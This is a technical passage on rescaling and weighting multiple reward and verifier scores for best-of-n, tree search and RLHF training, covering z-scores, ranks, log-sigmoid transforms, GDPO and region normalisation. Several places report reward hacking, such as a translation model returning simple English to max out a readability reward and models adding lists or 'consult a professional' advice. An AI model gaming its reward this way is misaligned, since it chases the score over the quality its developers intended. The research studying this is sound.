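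Z-scores computed over the pool behave the same way here. B leads A by 1.94 without E and trails by 0.44 with it. Replacing the scores with ranks doesn't fully prevent this either. If the lowest rank earns 1 point, B beats A by 5 points to 4 without E, but they tie at 6 with it because E ranks between them on the first score.

Decision analysts call this rank reversal. It is best known from the analytic hierarchy process, Thomas Saaty's 1970s method for choosing among options by several criteria. In 1983, Belton and Gear gave an example in which adding a copy of one option changed which original option ranked first. Defenders of the method replied that a new option can legitimately change a choice, for instance by making a rare quality common.

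That reply has some merit here too. If the second score often takes values like −10, a gap of 0.3 is trivial and A should win. But if E is a garbled output that the scorer handled badly, the gap may be large by normal standards, and B should win. Four candidates are too few to tell which is the case, but a few hundred earlier outputs would probably be enough. A larger pool of candidates only partly solves the problem, because one value of −10 among a hundred candidates otherwise like these three would still multiply the standard deviation of the second score by about eight.

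When each score's divisor is fixed in advance, the order of outputs A and B depends only on those two outputs. If the divisors are instead computed from the pool of candidates, a program that samples again can rank A above B in one run and below it in the next because the new pool contains a bad candidate.

### How recent systems choose

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) normalises scores within each prompt. The method tries to choose answers on which people will agree. It scores 16 candidates, each in its original form and in several rewordings, and treats large changes in a candidate's score across these versions as a sign of risk. When it uses three reward models, it computes each model's mean and spread over all the candidates and rewordings for the prompt. That is roughly 130 scores per model, but rewordings of one answer tend to score alike, so the estimates are less accurate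 than they would be with 130 independent answers.

In this system the mean matters as well as the spread, because the combined score gives the most weight to the lowest of the three scores. If one reward model added a constant −5 to its scores on a prompt and the other two added +5, the first would supply the lowest score for nearly every candidate and the others would hardly count. Subtracting each prompt's mean prevents this. Dividing by the prompt's spread has the side effect of changing how strongly the method penalises risk, since dividing the scores by 0.5 has the same effect on the choice as doubling the penalty setting on the raw scores. The method is therefore more cautious on prompts where the scores lie close together.

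Zou and colleagues compared one version with ordinary best-of-n on 500 prompts. That version won on 296 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36, as judged by the same three reward models. The two methods differ in their whole selection rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normalisation.

*SCORE*, the text-to-audio system, computes z-scores using a fixed mean and spread from its training dataset. Jung and colleagues compared it with adding up ranks within the candidate pool. In best-of-n the two were nearly equal, with 0.71 against 0.70 for match to the prompt (CLAP) and 6.21 for both on production quality (PQ). In an evolutionary search, which repeatedly copies and slightly alters the best unfinished candidates, *SCORE* led by 0.72 to 0.71 on CLAP and 6.34 to 6.16 on PQ. Ranks had the higher Inception Score, 12.03 to 11.93, although the paper claims that *SCORE* led on every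 measure. The comparison changes both the method (z-scores or ranks) and the reference outputs (a fixed dataset or the current pool), so either could explain the result.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation*, a later paper with the same first author, Jung, Rho and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed statistics may fail when the distribution of scores changes. They instead divide each score by a number that the program keeps updating from past scores. But those scores come from many prompts, so differences between prompts inflate the spreads calculated from them, just as they inflate fixed ones.

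The printed formula for adjusting the divisors also looks wrong. Its minimum gives any score with a spread below 1 a divisor of 1, which leaves that score unchanged. The audio-video synchronisation score, one of the two used in the main experiments, averages only about 0.2 and must have a spread much smaller than 1, yet it clearly influences the selection. The program probably uses a different formula.

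The experiments used two generators, JavisDiT with pools of 5 and MMDisCo with pools of 10. The figures are average percentage improvements over a single sample on seven measures:

| Method | JavisDiT, best-of-n | JavisDiT, evolutionary | MMDisCo, best-of-n | MMDisCo, evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks within the pool | 21.1 | 24.3 | 29.5 | 36.2 |
| Min–max within the pool | 22.3 | 26.6 | 29.8 | 37.6 |
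| Z-scores, fixed statistics | 23.4 | 28.5 | 32.1 | 46.8 |
| Adaptive divisors | 23.8 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 46.4 |

The adaptive method narrowly beats fixed z-scores in both comparisons on JavisDiT and narrowly loses in both on MMDisCo, which is weak support for the criticism. The two wins also depend on the arbitrary zero point of one of the seven measures, VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, because moving that zero changes the percentage improvement. Lowering every VideoReward score by 1 would not change which candidate either method selects. But it would change the JavisDiT averages to 18.1 for z-scores and 17.5 for the adaptive method in best-of-n, and to 22.0 and 21.7 in the evolutionary search, so z-scores would win all four comparisons.

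The two pool-based methods do worse than z-scores in every column, and moving the zero point in this way doesn't close the gap. That fits the worry about small pools, because with five candidates, min–max scaling gives the best one a 1 and the worst a 0 on each score, however close together they are. But the formula again changes along with the set of outputs, so none of these comparisons isolates the choice of outputs. An experiment that did would have to use z-scores throughout and change only the answers used to compute the mean and spread.

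## Choosing a common scale and the weights

Once a program has reference outputs for each score, it needs a formula that puts the scores on a common scale and a weight for each score. The formula determines how much an extreme value can affect the combined score. The weights should depend on how well each score tracks quality, which can't be inferred from the score's spread.

### Six ways to rescale a score

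In the table, r is a candidate's raw score, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation over the reference outputs. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

| Method | Formula | Keeps | Discards | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | z = (r − μ) / s | Relative size of every gap | Level and units | Roughly bell-shaped scores |
| Min–max | (r − min) / (max − min) | Relative size of every gap | Level and units | Scores with fixed, meaningful limits |
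| Rank | 1 + number of candidates in the pool that score lower | Order | Size of every gap | Scores whose order is all one trusts |
| Quantile | Share of reference outputs scoring r or less | Order, and how unusual a score is | Size of gaps, and order beyond the reference extremes | Skewed scores with many reference outputs |
| Clipping | z, cut off at −c and +c | Gaps inside the limits | All differences beyond them | Well-behaved scores with a few wild values |
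| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | Order, and gaps well below r_ref | Most of the gaps above r_ref | Reward models for qualities an answer must combine |

Z-scores and min–max scaling are linear, so a lead of 2 always counts twice as much as a lead of 1. The other methods are not linear, which can change the winner. Suppose candidate A has z-scores of 4 and −1.5 on two scores, and candidate B has 1 on both. A wins on the sum of z-scores, by 2.5 to 2.0. Clipping the z-scores at ±2 makes B win by 2.0 to 0.5. B also wins with quantiles (1.68 to 1.07, if the scores are normally distributed) and with the log-sigmoid (−0.63 to −1.72, with the reference at the mean). B should win if a score of 4 is more likely to be a scoring error than a sign of exceptional quality, which depends on how heavy the tails of the errors are.

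Min–max scaling gives scores the same range but not the same standard deviation. In a pool of 16 candidates, a normally distributed score has a standard deviation of about 0.28 after scaling, while a pass-or-fail score that half the candidates pass has one of 0.5. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the pass-or-fail score contributes about three-quarters of the variance of their sum.

A quantile is a candidate's rank within a fixed reference set instead of the current pool. Both ranks and quantiles shrink differences among the highest scores. For a normally distributed score, dropping from one standard deviation above the mean to the mean lowers a candidate's percentile by 34 points, but dropping from three to two lowers it by only 2. With 200 reference outputs, every candidate that beats them all gets the same quantile, so a search over thousands of candidates can't distinguish the best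 ones on that score. Clipping has the same effect above its upper limit, so only the other scores can separate those candidates.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of what the combined score should mean. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that an answer is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is its score and r_ref is the score of the reference answer.

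Their aim is a model that gives the answers the original model would give, restricted to good ones. The probability of an answer y should then be proportional to

π₀(y) · P(good | y)^(1/γ)

where π₀ is the original model and γ controls how strongly the condition applies. Training a model to maximise a score u, with a penalty of strength γ for moving away from the original model, ideally gives probabilities proportional to π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/γ). The two expressions match if u = log P(good | y), which is log σ(r − r_ref).

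Adding the transformed scores gives the logarithm of a product of probabilities. If the judgements on different qualities are independent for a given answer, that product is the probability that the answer is good in every respect. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another has 45% and 99%. The raw scores, which are log-odds, add up to 4.39 for both answers. The sum of the transformed scores is higher for the more balanced first answer, which has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities, compared with 45% for the second.

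The curve is almost a straight line well below the reference and almost flat well above it. Raising a score from 5 points below the reference to 4 points below adds 0.99, while raising it from 4 above to 5 above adds 0.01. A very high score on one quality therefore can't make up for a very low score on another.

The transform can't affect best-of-n on a single score. To test it on two scores, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters, on Anthropic's datasets of human preferences (44,000 and 42,000 examples). They then ran best-of-n with n from 1 to 191. For comparison, they tried nine weightings of the raw scores and kept the best, which weighted them equally. For the transform, they set r_ref to the estimated median score of the original model's answers to each prompt. They counted an answer as a win if a larger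 reward model scored it above the median for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Wang and colleagues found that the transformed sum won more often. The two reward models had the same size and design, and the raw sum had tuned weights, so the improvement probably comes from the shape of the curve and not from correcting a mismatch in spread. However, the test favours the transform because it counts answers that are good enough on both qualities, which is what the transform is designed to produce. The judge was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

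The reference has to fit the prompt. In a training experiment on helpfulness, using a fixed reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, so zero can be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another. The reference also serves as a weight. Lowering it for one quality puts more answers on the flat part of the curve, which reduces that quality's influence on which answer is chosen.

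The formula treats r − r_ref as log-odds, which is reasonable for a Bradley–Terry reward model but not for a log-likelihood, where a difference of 6 may only reflect a longer answer. If a verifier already estimates the probability that a solution is correct, no reference is needed, and the same argument gives the logarithm of that probability.

Results on whether the transform also prevents over-optimisation are mixed. In training, Wang and colleagues found that it reduced two tricks that raised reward, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transforms by training a 2-billion-parameter model on one reward and measuring how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the starting model, after a correction for length:

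| Transform of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Z-score | 0.03% |
| Clipping | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Min–max | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid avoided most of the collapse but left the model slightly worse than it started. Z-scoring did not help, as expected, since rescaling a single reward doesn't change which answers score highest. Min–max scaling doesn't change the order either, but it may have helped by making the reward small relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model. A plain best-of-n search has no such penalty.

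Fu and colleagues recommend the plain sigmoid because it is bounded on both sides. When scores are added, however, the lower bound limits how much a very low score can reduce the total. An answer with probabilities of 1% and 99.5% gets 1.005, slightly more than the 1.0 for an answer with 50% and 50%, although the first almost certainly fails one of the two criteria. Adding log-sigmoids instead ranks the second answer far higher.

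### Equal spread is not equal reliability

None of these formulas takes account of how accurate a score is. Suppose the candidates' true quality U is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and two proxies measure it:

P₁ = U + noise with a standard deviation of 0.5
P₂ = 10 × (U + noise with a standard deviation of 2)

The noise terms are normal and independent. P₂ is the less accurate proxy, but its scores are ten times as large. For any combination of the two proxies, the expected quality of the winner is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (1.77 for n = 16) multiplied by the combination's correlation with U.

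| Selection by | Correlation with U | Expected quality, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| P₂ alone | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Raw sum | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Equal sum of z-scores | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| P₁ alone | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| Best weights | 0.90 | 1.59 |

In the raw sum, P₁ contributes only 2% of the variance, so the result is close to using P₂ alone. Z-scoring the proxies fixes most of that, but their equally weighted sum is still worse than P₁ alone because half the weight goes to a proxy that is mostly noise. With equal weights, adding a second proxy to P₁ helps only if its noise has a standard deviation below about 0.93.

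When both proxies are in units of quality, the best weight for each is proportional to 1 divided by its noise variance. Here the weights are 4 for P₁ and 0.25 for P₂, a ratio of 16 to 1. The equivalent ratio for z-scores is 8 to 1, because z-scoring has already shrunk P₂ more than P₁. Even with these weights, the combined score is barely better than P₁ alone.

With normal, independent errors like these, quality never falls as n grows, even with the raw sum. But bad scaling wastes computation, because the raw sum would need more than a thousand candidates to match the quality P₁ alone reaches with 16.

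### The case for equal weights

Finding the best weights requires knowing how accurate each proxy is, and often nobody does. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Dawes argued that equal weights work well in this situation. One example uses test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how professors would later rate 111 graduate students. An equal sum of the three standardised measures had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for weights fitted to half the students and tested on the rest, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements.

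In three of the four studies Dawes lists, equal weights did better than fitted weights on new cases. The exception was a diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients from 11 test scores, where fitted weights reached 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. That study had by far the most data per predictor. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they beat equal weights on new cases. For three scores, that means at least 45 to 60 answers of known quality, and probably more if many of them answer the same prompt.

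Equal weights do well partly because the correlation changes little near the best weights. In the two-proxy model, the best possible correlation is 0.900. Weighting the z-scores 4 to 1 in favour of P₁ gives 0.896, and 2 to 1 still gives 0.87, but wrongly weighting them 1 to 2 gives 0.70. If we can't tell which proxy is better, equal weights are therefore the better choice, because they guarantee 0.80, which is more than the average of 0.87 and 0.70. Picking one proxy at random would average only 0.67.

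Dawes attaches conditions to this advice. The program must standardise the scores before adding them, since adding raw scores would be "nonsensical". We must also know whether a higher value of each score is better. The divergence score in SC-MCTS* doesn't clearly meet this condition, since it measures only disagreement. The flatness also depends on the scores not being negatively correlated. Dawes judges weights by correlation over all cases, but a search keeps only the top candidate out of perhaps hundreds, and a score that ranks ordinary candidates well may still be unreliable at the top.

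Agreement between proxies can sometimes replace labelled answers. If three proxies have independent errors, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the first two, then the first proxy's correlation with quality is

√(r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃)

With a third proxy in the model, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correlations between proxies are 0.40, 0.63 and 0.32, and the formula correctly gives 0.89 for P₁. Two proxies are not enough to calculate this value, because a correlation of 0.40 fits equally well whichever of them is better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a system that also weights verifiers without correct answers to learn from. It first turns their scores into pass-or-fail verdicts, then applies statistical methods for combining unreliable labels.

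### Scores that overlap

Weighting every score equally can still give some qualities more weight than others, because several scores may measure the same quality. If two of three z-scores are nearly identical and the third is independent, those two together contribute about 80% of the variance of the equally weighted sum.

Jung and colleagues selected outputs from two audio-video generators using VideoReward, which rates how well the video fits the prompt, and an audio-video synchronisation score. This raised VideoReward by 0.31 points on one generator and 0.53 on the other. When they added two more scores, both involving audio, the VideoReward gains fell to 0.18 and 0.31. They suggest that the extra scores gave audio too much weight, and that the synchronisation score already covered much of what the extra scores measure.

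A possible correction is whitening, which transforms the z-scores into uncorrelated components before adding them. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried it in training and showed that it can reverse a score's effect. If two rewards have weights a and b, whitening makes the smaller weight negative whenever the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so the program penalises answers for something its designer wanted. In their mathematics runs, where the two rewards were almost identical, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Dropping one of two near copies, or halving the weight of each, is safer.

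Two scores can also be correlated because both track quality. In the two-proxy model, P₁ and P₂ have a correlation of 0.40 for this reason, and removing the overlap would remove some of what we want to select for. We therefore need to know whether a correlation between proxies comes from shared quality or shared errors before correcting for it.

### Evidence from training: GDPO

Some of the best evidence on rescaling comes from training, where the same problem occurs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, called rollouts, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable. How much it changes a rollout's probability depends on a number called the advantage. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and use the total's z-score within the group as the advantage. Because the z-score is computed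 after the addition, it ranks the rollouts in the same order as the raw sum.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability had the larger spread, and one model trained on the raw sum stopped writing Japanese and returned simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. They also trained models on the sum of the z-scored rewards. Across five combinations of model and target language, a separate language model rated these models' translations above the untrained model's 68% to 89% of the time, compared with 33% to 66% for models trained on the raw sum.

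*GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), by Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (January 2026), also z-scores each reward within the group before adding the results. It then normalises the sum over the whole training batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

They motivate the change with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better rollout then wins on both rewards. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. (They also claim that GDPO can separate three rollouts with equal totals, using rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1. That example is wrong, because the two sets of z-scores are exact opposites and cancel.)

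This argument doesn't apply to best-of-n, which picks the better rollout in both cases, regardless of the margin. For search, the relevant point from GDPO is that rescaling the scores before adding them can change how the rollouts rank.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task:

- **Tool calling.** The rewards were correctness, from −3 to 3, and format, 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. With a 3-billion-parameter model the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 points.
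- **Mathematics.** The rewards were a correct answer and a length of at most 4,000 tokens. Over three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in four. It had fewer overlong answers in all 15. With the smallest model, accuracy under GRPO began to fall after about 400 training steps, while under GDPO it kept rising.
- **Coding.** With two rewards, GDPO passed 1 to 3 percentage points more tests on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

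The gains are moderate but fairly consistent. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO in all settings is too strong for the accuracy results in mathematics. Both mathematics rewards were 0 or 1, so their scales differed much less than those of a log-likelihood and a probability. The benefit could be larger for a search that adds a log-likelihood to a probability, but these experiments don't measure it.

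Later results with GDPO vary. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO improved accuracy by 2% on average over GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training with small budgets, has a chapter on GDPO titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

### Setting priorities with a threshold

Liu and colleagues found that giving the more important reward a larger weight often fails to prioritise it when the other reward is much easier to earn. In their mathematics experiments, a model could earn the length reward just by writing less, and that reward rose nearly to its maximum within about 100 steps while accuracy dropped.

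With the weight on correctness held at 1, lowering the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model wrote overlong answers. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only when the weight on length was cut to 0.25.

What worked was to pay the easier reward only after the harder one reached a threshold t:

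easier reward = its usual value if the harder reward ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

In the mathematics runs, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The results on AIME were:

| Training | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
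| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the threshold, GDPO beat the untrained model on both measures. Changing the weights also began to work as intended, with overlong answers becoming steadily more common as the weight on length fell.

No model learns to favour the easier reward during a search, but z-scoring can cause a similar problem. Suppose 8 of 16 candidates are right and 15 of 16 are short enough. The z-scores of right and wrong answers differ by 2, while those of short and overlong answers differ by 4.1, because a score that only one candidate fails puts that candidate many standard deviations below the mean. If the overlong answer is right, it scores 2.1 points lower overall than a short wrong one. With the threshold rule, a wrong answer gets no credit for being short, so every right answer ranks above every wrong one for any positive weights.

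The rule is reliable only if the score it checks is accurate. Liu and colleagues compared each answer with a known solution, whereas a search usually has only a learned verifier. A wrong answer that the verifier scores above the threshold then receives both rewards. Small errors also matter more near the threshold, since a solution scored 0.49 may lose the whole second reward while one scored 0.51 keeps it.

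A threshold can have both an upper and a lower limit. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train image-captioning models and reward good language only if the caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption. This reward needs both limits because a model can mention more of the image by writing too much, or make fewer mistakes by writing too little.

### When a score barely varies

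If a verifier's scores for a pool have a standard deviation of only 0.003, z-scoring turns a gap of 0.006 into two standard deviations. That gap can outweigh a real lead of 1.5 standard deviations on another score, even if trivially rewording the answers would change the verifier's scores by 0.006.

GDPO is open to this problem because it calculates the spread separately for each prompt. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, it weights each reward by 1 over that reward's standard deviation on the prompt, so a reward gets the most weight where it varies least. They point out that this matters mainly for continuous rewards. With four rollouts, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is either 0 or between 0.50 and 0.58. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies how the training of language-model agents can break down, derives a lower bound on the error that GRPO's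 own division by the spread introduces into each update. For a given amount of noise, a spread ten times smaller makes the bound on the squared error a hundred times higher.

Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, which prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal. Chen and colleagues describe the constant as a guard against nearly constant rewards, but at 0.0001, the value Olaleye and colleagues use, the gap of 0.006 still counts as 1.94 standard deviations.

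It works better to set a fixed minimum spread, s_min, and divide by s or s_min, whichever is larger. With s_min = 0.05, the gap of 0.006 counts as only 0.12. A sensible minimum is how much a score changes when an answer is reworded without changing its content, which one can measure by scoring several rewordings of a few dozen answers. Dividing by the pooled within-prompt spread also prevents the problem.

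## Normalising region by region when a score has several clusters

A single mean and standard deviation describe a score badly if its values fall into separate clusters. Suppose half of the reference outputs have log-likelihoods around −40, with a standard deviation of 5, and the other half around −10, with a standard deviation of 4. The combined mean is −25 and the combined standard deviation is 15.7, although hardly any output scores near −25. A 5-point lead is one standard deviation within the lower cluster, but z-scoring with the combined values shrinks it to 0.32, so the z-score mostly reflects which cluster an output belongs to.

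Region normalisation divides the score's range into one region per cluster and z-scores each value using its own region's mean and standard deviation. This removes the gap between clusters, along with any information about quality that the gap contained. Gao and colleagues use this normalisation in SC-MCTS*, where they call it the Multi-RM (multi-reward-model) method.

### The Multi-RM method

The method needs no training and no correct answers:

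1. Choose M problems and have the large language model write N solutions to each.
2. Compute the three scores (divergence, log-likelihood and self-evaluation) for all M × N solutions.
3. For each score, look at the distribution of its values and choose boundaries b₁ < b₂ < … < b_{K+1} that separate K regions. Gao and colleagues do this by hand, not with a clustering algorithm.
4. Record the mean and spread of the values in each region.
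5. Z-score each new value with the mean and spread of the region it falls in.
6. Multiply each normalised score by a weight and add the results.
7. Run the tree search on this total, updating the means and spreads along the way.

Equation 1 in the paper defines the statistics for step 4. With c_k as the number of values in region k, and both sums running over the values R_i with b_k ≤ R_i < b_{k+1}, it is

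μ_k = (1/c_k) Σ R_i and σ_k = √( (1/c_k) Σ (R_i − μ_k)² )

Equation 2 normalises a new output x:

R_norm(x) = (R(x) − μ_k*) / σ_k*, where k* is the largest k with b_k ≤ R(x)

If a score has only one region, this is an ordinary z-score.

At least one printing of Equation 1 has b₁ as the lower limit instead of b_k, which must be a slip. With 100 values in each cluster of the example, that version would sum all 200 values and divide by 100, giving the upper region a mean of −50. Equation 2 also has a gap at each end, because a search can produce a log-likelihood below b₁, which belongs to no region, or above b_{K+1}, for which the program has no statistics. Setting the outer boundaries to minus and plus infinity closes both gaps.

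Gao and colleagues don't report K, M, N, the weights or the boundaries, so nobody can reproduce the method exactly from the paper. They write that some scores "span multiple regions" but don't report which ones. On Blocksworld, they describe log-likelihood as normal and the other two scores as half-normal (shaped like one half of a bell curve). Both shapes have only one cluster, so the Multi-RM method may have been close to plain z-scoring there.

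Half-normal scores are still skewed after z-scoring. The lowest possible divergence is only 1.3 standard deviations below the mean of such a distribution, while a high one can be three or more above it. Divergence can therefore raise a candidate's combined score much more than it can lower it. Self-evaluation can lower the score much more than raise it, because a log-probability can't exceed zero.

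### Why the order reverses at every boundary

Region normalisation always changes the order of some pairs of values on opposite sides of each boundary, whereas an ordinary z-score preserves the order of all values.

As the raw score rises past the boundary b between region k and the region above it, the normalised score drops from positive to negative. Every reference value in region k is less than b, so their mean μ_k is too. A raw score just below b therefore gets a normalised score close to (b − μ_k)/σ_k, which is positive. Every reference value in the upper region is at least b, and they can't all equal b because the spread σ_{k+1} would then be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Their mean μ_{k+1} is therefore greater than b, so a raw score of exactly b gets (b − μ_{k+1})/σ_{k+1}, which is negative.

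The normalised score drops at every boundary, wherever the boundaries are placed, so a score with K regions has K − 1 drops. In the example, let the boundary be −20. Just below it, the normalised score is (−20 + 40)/5 = +4, and at the boundary it is (−20 + 10)/4 = −2.5. A raw score of −30 becomes +2, while −18 becomes −2. After normalisation, every raw score between −50 and −20 outranks −18.

Normalising each region separately keeps an output's position within its region but discards which region it came from. This distorts comparisons between regions for all values, not only those near the boundary. If the clusters have the same shape, their normalised scores have the same distribution, so an output from the lower region scores higher than one from the upper region half the time.

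Region normalisation can rank a lower raw score above a higher one, so it can change the winner even in best-of-n on a single score. None of the six rescaling methods in the earlier comparison can reverse the order of two raw scores.

Cutting where there is no real gap is worse still. If a single bell curve is split at its mean, a value just below the mean gets +1.3 and a value just above it gets −1.3. Many outputs lie close to that boundary, with almost identical raw scores. Gao and colleagues limit the method to scores with clearly distinct clusters, which keeps most outputs away from the boundaries. But a few dozen values from one bell curve can easily show a gap by chance, and a person choosing boundaries by eye may mistake it for a real one.

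### When clusters reflect length or action type

Discarding the region is right if the region has nothing to do with quality. Blocksworld is a plausible example. When the planner is holding a block, it can either put it down or stack it on another. "Put down the blue block" has five words, while "stack the orange block on top of the blue block" has ten. Raw log-likelihood favours short text, so it tends to favour putting the block down, whichever move is better. If the two kinds of move form two clusters, normalising each cluster separately compares each move with others of its kind.

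Clusters can also come from differences between problems. The Blocksworld problems need 2 to 12 steps, so a pool of complete plans would mix short plans with high log-likelihoods and long plans with low ones. Candidates for any one problem would mostly fall in the same region. Region normalisation would therefore work much like measuring the mean and spread separately for each prompt, but it would go wrong for a problem whose candidates fall on both sides of a boundary between regions.

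Even in these favourable cases, the score does not reliably show which group an answer belongs to. In the example, suppose the lower cluster consists of long answers and the upper one of short answers. An exceptionally good long answer with a log-likelihood of −19.9 falls in the upper region because its log-likelihood is so high for a long answer. Its normalised score there is about −2.5, whereas it would have been +4 among long answers.

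If the cause of the clusters is known, a program can avoid this by grouping answers by that cause. *Stratified GRPO* (2025) does so when training search agents, which are language models that alternate between writing text and querying a search engine. The paper argues that answers that took different numbers of queries are "not directly comparable", and that comparing them with one shared average introduces a "cross-stratum bias". Its method groups the answers by a feature such as the number of queries and normalises within each group. An answer's score doesn't affect which group it is in, so the order within each group is always preserved.

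Length has no natural groups. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how a reward model's scores depend on an answer's length in characters without grouping answers. For each length, it fits a straight line to a fixed fraction of the dataset with the most similar lengths, giving nearer answers more weight. The fitted value estimates the average reward at that length, which the program can subtract from an answer's score. This correction varies smoothly with length. For log-likelihoods, whose spread also grows with length, the program would also divide by a local estimate of the spread.

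Both methods assume that the feature doesn't matter for quality. If answers based on more queries are more accurate, or longer answers are more complete, normalising by that feature removes a real difference in quality.

### When clusters reflect quality

A verifier's scores often form clusters because it can clearly distinguish most right solutions from wrong ones. Most scores are then near 1 or near 0, and the gap between the two clusters is the most useful information the scores provide.

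Suppose 90% of the answers in the upper region are right and 10% of those in the lower region are, and an answer's position within its region is unrelated to correctness. Choosing the highest raw score gives a right answer 90% of the time, provided the pool contains at least one answer from the upper region. After region normalisation, if the regions are equally large and have the same shape, the winner is equally likely to come from either region, so it is right 50% of the time, which is no better than picking at random.

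To find out which case applies, one can label a few hundred answers as right or wrong and compare the share of right answers in each region. If 80 of 100 answers in the upper region are right and 40 of 100 in the lower one, the difference of 40 points has a standard error of about 6, so an answer's region is clearly related to its quality. If the counts are 62 and 58, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of about 7. This is compatible with no difference but also with a difference of 15 points, so more labels would help.

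The comparison should use answers to the same problem. Short Blocksworld plans have higher log-likelihoods and also solve easier problems, so a comparison pooled across problems would find more right answers in the upper region even if plans there were no better than other plans for the same problem. A simple test is to pair every right answer with every wrong answer to the same problem and count how often the right one scores higher, first with raw scores and then with normalised ones. In the verifier example, the right answer would score higher in 90% of pairs before region normalisation and 50% after. If the share falls like this, the program should not use region normalisation for that score.

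### Two repairs

An older method from a different field keeps the information that Multi-RM discards. *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to generate realistic rows for data tables. In the paper's eight real datasets, 57 of the 123 continuous columns had several clusters. Its "mode-specific normalization" fits a mixture of bell curves to each column. For each value, it computes the probability that the value belongs to each curve, draws one curve at random according to those probabilities, subtracts that curve's mean from the value and divides by four times the curve's standard deviation.

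Xu and colleagues store this number with an indicator of which curve they used, such as [0, 0, 1] for the third of three. The number and the indicator together determine the original value, but Multi-RM keeps only the number.

A search needs a single score, so it can't simply store the indicator, but it can turn the indicator into an offset. This is the first repair:

R_offset(x) = (R(x) − μ_k*) / σ_k* + a_k*

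Here a_k is a constant for region k, learned from labelled answers, for instance with a logistic regression that predicts correctness from the normalised score and the region. Suppose 80% of answers in the upper region are correct and 40% in the lower, a difference in log-odds of about 1.8. If one unit of normalised score adds 0.5 to the log-odds, then being in the upper region adds as much as about 1.8/0.5, or 3.6, units of normalised score. If the region makes no difference, the learned constants are about equal and the method reduces to Multi-RM.

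The second repair needs no labels. It replaces each value with its quantile, using one reference set for the whole range. The map never decreases, so it can't reverse the order of two outputs. It also closes the gaps between clusters, because very few reference outputs lie there.

The table applies each method to four raw scores from the example, with half of the reference outputs in each cluster:

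| Raw score | Plain z-score | Region z-score | With learned offset | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −0.96 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| −30 | −0.32 | +2 | 2.0 | 49% |
| −18 | +0.45 | −2 | 1.6 | 51% |
| −10 | +0.96 | 0 | 3.6 | 75% |

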